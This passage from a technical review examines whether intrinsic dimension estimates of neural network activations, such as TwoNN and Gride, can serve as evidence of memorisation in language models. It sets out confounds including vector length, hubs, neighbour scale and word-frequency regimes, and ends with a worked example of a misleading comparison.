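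The lengths of the activation vectors grew much as the distances did, and Schulte and Rügamer consider this expansion a likely driver of the estimates. Length alone can't explain them, because enlarging the whole cloud evenly leaves every ratio between distances the same, so the expansion must be uneven in some way. In the convolutional image classifiers, the estimates rose at first even though the vectors mostly became shorter from layer to layer.

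Capelli's analysis of noise suggests how this might happen. If each point gains its own component, unrelated to the others, every squared distance grows by roughly the same amount A. The estimate then grows by a factor of about 1 + A/r², where r is the original distance between neighbours, so it doubles when A equals r². Schulte and Rügamer suggest that language models do something similar when they add each prompt's context to its last-token vector, which would move the vectors apart. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the size of the rise.

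Variation in length between points has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, generated artificial data with 70 dimensions and gave each point a random overall size. An established estimator that uses both distances and angles returned 22.8. When they divided out the sizes, it returned 71.9. If the vectors of memorised examples varied more in length than those of other examples, the memorised group could appear to have fewer dimensions for this reason alone. Huang and colleagues distinguish estimates from true dimension, and treat their layer-by-layer curves as descriptions of geometry.

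Individual points can distort the estimates too. As the dimension grows, a few points near the centre of a cloud tend to become hubs, meaning that they are neighbours of very many other points. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) attributes inflated estimates for a language model's table of token vectors to such a hub. Ansuini and colleagues argue that taking small random subsets would remove hubs, so an estimate that stays stable across them is unlikely to depend on hubs.

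### Whether the estimates measure the spread of variance

Schulte and Rügamer found that the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues matched the estimated dimension most closely. This entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank, so it is high when the variance is spread over many directions. In all three language models and several image models, both the entropy and the estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell later. Schulte and Rügamer propose that the estimates reflect how widely variance is spread over linear directions.

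A layer can spread variance more evenly, so a rise in entropy doesn't conflict with the theorem. But the evidence for the match consists of curves with similar shapes, and other findings show that the two quantities don't always change together. The Gaussian points that Ansuini and colleagues generated had the same entropy as the real layer by construction, but a far higher TwoNN estimate. Mordacq and colleagues found that accuracy fell with intrinsic dimension and rose with effective rank, which would be odd if both measured the same spread.

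Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, found a similar split in language models. They measured last-token vectors for sets of 10,000 sentences in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The TwoNN estimate stayed at around 10 regardless of the number of coordinates. The number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variance grew in proportion to the number of coordinates and reached the thousands.

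The two measures also responded to different properties of the sentences. Lee and colleagues varied how freely words could combine, then shuffled the words to destroy the meaning. By the end of training, the TwoNN estimate tracked the variety of meaningful combinations, while the linear measure tracked the variety of word sequences, whether or not they made sense.

These results are evidence against treating a TwoNN estimate as an indirect measure of entropy, and Schulte and Rügamer recommend reporting entropy alongside the estimates. The results don't refute the observation about layers, because two quantities can rise and fall together within one model but not across models or datasets.

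### Comparing groups at one layer

The theorem compares successive layers for the same inputs. It doesn't rule out a real difference between two groups of examples at one layer, or between the same layer early and late in training. Most of the evidence on memorisation consists of such comparisons, so the theorem doesn't refute it. But the errors in the estimates depend on sample size, density, vector lengths and the true dimension, and memorised examples may differ from others in any of these, so comparing their estimates needs a separate justification.

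*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on two sets of sentences that differed in only one repeated word. One set joined its clauses with "and", and the other nested them with "that", as in "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting". In all six language models tested, the nested sentences had higher estimates from roughly the middle layers onwards. The true dimension of both sets is zero, so the higher estimates reflect some other difference in how the models represented the sentences.

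Baroni and colleagues also noted that the estimates largely followed the length of the inputs, and that smaller datasets may have given lower estimates. They therefore interpret only differences between matched sets. Even these differences can depend on the layer. In the earlier layers, sentences with a clause in the middle had higher estimates than sentences with the clause at the end, but in four of the six models the order reversed in later layers.

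A harder problem is that the estimates depend on the scale of each unit's activation. In a ReLU network, we can make one unit's activation 10,000 times larger and divide its outgoing weights by 10,000 without changing any output. If that unit encodes the width of the strip described above, the estimate changes from 1 to 2, although neither the true dimension nor what the network has memorised has changed. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) proposes a test of validity based on invariance to changes of this kind, and notes that manifold dimension, covariance rank and effective rank need not agree. One simple precaution is to rescale every unit to the same variance and check whether the result of a comparison still holds.

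### Dimension at a finite scale

One reply to Schulte and Rügamer is that an estimate is meant to measure the rate at which neighbours accumulate at a certain distance, not the limit, so it can be informative even when the limit is zero. Capelli takes this view of the molecule whose estimated dimension stayed well below 24, arguing that the low estimates don't contradict the true value because they count only the directions visible at the distances between the sampled points.

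The reply works best when the estimate settles on one value over a range of distances, which noise can prevent. Capelli shows that for noisy data on a d-dimensional surface, the error from curvature and uneven density shrinks as the number of points N grows, but noise adds an error that grows in proportion to N^(2/d). The estimate is close to the surface's dimension only at intermediate values of N where both errors are small, and there may be no such values.

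Some sets have no such range. *Symmetry without a manifold* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) studied the ideal solution to modular addition, which places the numbers at perfectly regular positions. TwoNN can't give an estimate for these positions, just as it can't for the regular polygons of memorised examples. Disturbing the positions slightly produced an estimate, but it was inversely proportional to the size of the disturbance over a thirtyfold range. A doughnut-shaped surface disturbed in the same way gave a stable value near 2.

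In a trained network that solved addition modulo 47 perfectly, Kam and colleagues estimated the dimension of the learned number vectors at 68, more than the 64 coordinates the vectors have. Estimates in studies of grokking could go wrong in the same way, because the finished solution has the same kind of regularity. This doesn't overturn the results of the grokking studies, since they measured later representations of whole sums, and their estimates fell with generalisation rather than rising sharply.

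Even a stable estimate may measure something unexpected. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (August 2026), Osman, Baroni and Macocco asked how the variety of words in a dataset affects its estimated dimension. They collected sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, cut each passage off at a noun, and took that noun's vector. One set used a single noun 10,000 times, another used 25 nouns 400 times each, and so on up to a set with 10,000 different nouns.

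Vectors for the same word cluster together, so the estimate depends on whether the neighbours it uses include any from outside the cluster. If it uses the k nearest neighbours and each word occurs more than k times, all the neighbours can be the same word. The estimate then describes how one word varies with context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. If each word occurs fewer times, some neighbours must be other words, and the estimate begins to reflect how words differ from one another, which is the global regime. With N passages in total, the switch begins when the number of different words reaches N/k.

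In eight language models, the switch occurred where this formula predicts, with both the maximum-likelihood estimator and Gride. Sets with fewer different words had higher estimates in the local regime and lower estimates in the global regime. In the late layers, clusters became looser, and sets near the switch showed an additional peak unrelated to how the model processes language.

Osman and colleagues show that this can easily mislead. In ordinary text, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of the model Qwen3-8B. With k = 128, however, the two groups were in different regimes, because the 43 or so prepositions occurred about 230 times each on average and the more than 2,600 nouns only about four times each. When both groups contained 25 words with 400 occurrences each, prepositions had the higher estimate.

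### Conditions for reading a difference as memorisation

These findings suggest five conditions under which a difference in estimated dimension is reasonable evidence of memorisation.

- Both groups come from the same layer and contain the same number of points. Otherwise changes in scale between layers, or in the distance between neighbours, can produce the difference.
- The researcher states which points form each cloud. For classifiers trained on wrong labels, for example, grouping by the given labels and grouping by the true ones can give opposite results.
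- The groups match in complexity and duplication. They should be about equally simple or predictable, and contain similar numbers of near-copies and similarly sized clusters. Vector lengths should vary by similar amounts.
- The difference keeps its sign over a range of neighbour distances and subset sizes.
- The difference is larger in the model that memorised the examples than in a baseline model that didn't. The baseline could be a model trained without those examples, or an earlier version of the same model.

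The last condition suggests a simple calculation:

effect of memorising = (memorised − other, in the model) − (memorised − other, in the baseline)

If the estimates are 8 and 12 in the model and 9 and 12 in the baseline, the raw difference in the model is −4, but the baseline difference is −3, so only −1 can be due to memorising. The detectors that subtract a less-trained model's curvature use the same idea. Arnold's comparison of rare passages in language models does not subtract a baseline.

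Meeting all five conditions would connect the difference to memorisation. It still wouldn't show that the true dimension differs, and for text it can't.

### A reading that goes wrong

Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 passages that a language model has memorised and 2,000 that it hasn't. She takes the last-token vectors from one layer and uses Gride to estimate the dimension of each set from the distances to the 16th and 32nd nearest neighbours. The estimate is 6 for the memorised passages and 15 for the others, and she concludes that the model stores memorised text in fewer dimensions.

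Both estimates use the same layer and sample size, but the passages fall into families of different sizes. The memorised passages, mostly legal notices and licences, form 40 families of 50 passages with similar wording, while the others form 1,000 families of two. All 32 neighbours of a memorised passage can therefore come from its own family, but nearly all the neighbours of any other passage must come from other families. This means the estimate of 6 describes variation within a family, while the estimate of 15 describes variation between families.

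She could have noticed this by repeating the measurement at a larger scale. The third row of the table shows what she would find if she replaced the comparison group with unmemorised passages that also form 40 families of 50.

| Comparison | Memorised | Not memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 16th and 32nd neighbours | 6 | 15 |
| 128th and 256th neighbours | 14 | 15 |
| 16th and 32nd neighbours, matched families | 6 | 5 |

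At the larger scale, both groups' neighbours come mostly from other families, and the gap between their estimates nearly disappears. With matched families, the memorised passages have the slightly higher estimate, so she had the direction of the difference wrong. She would also have found the mistake by testing a model that wasn't trained on any of the passages. If that model also gives 6 and 15, memorisation can't have caused the difference.
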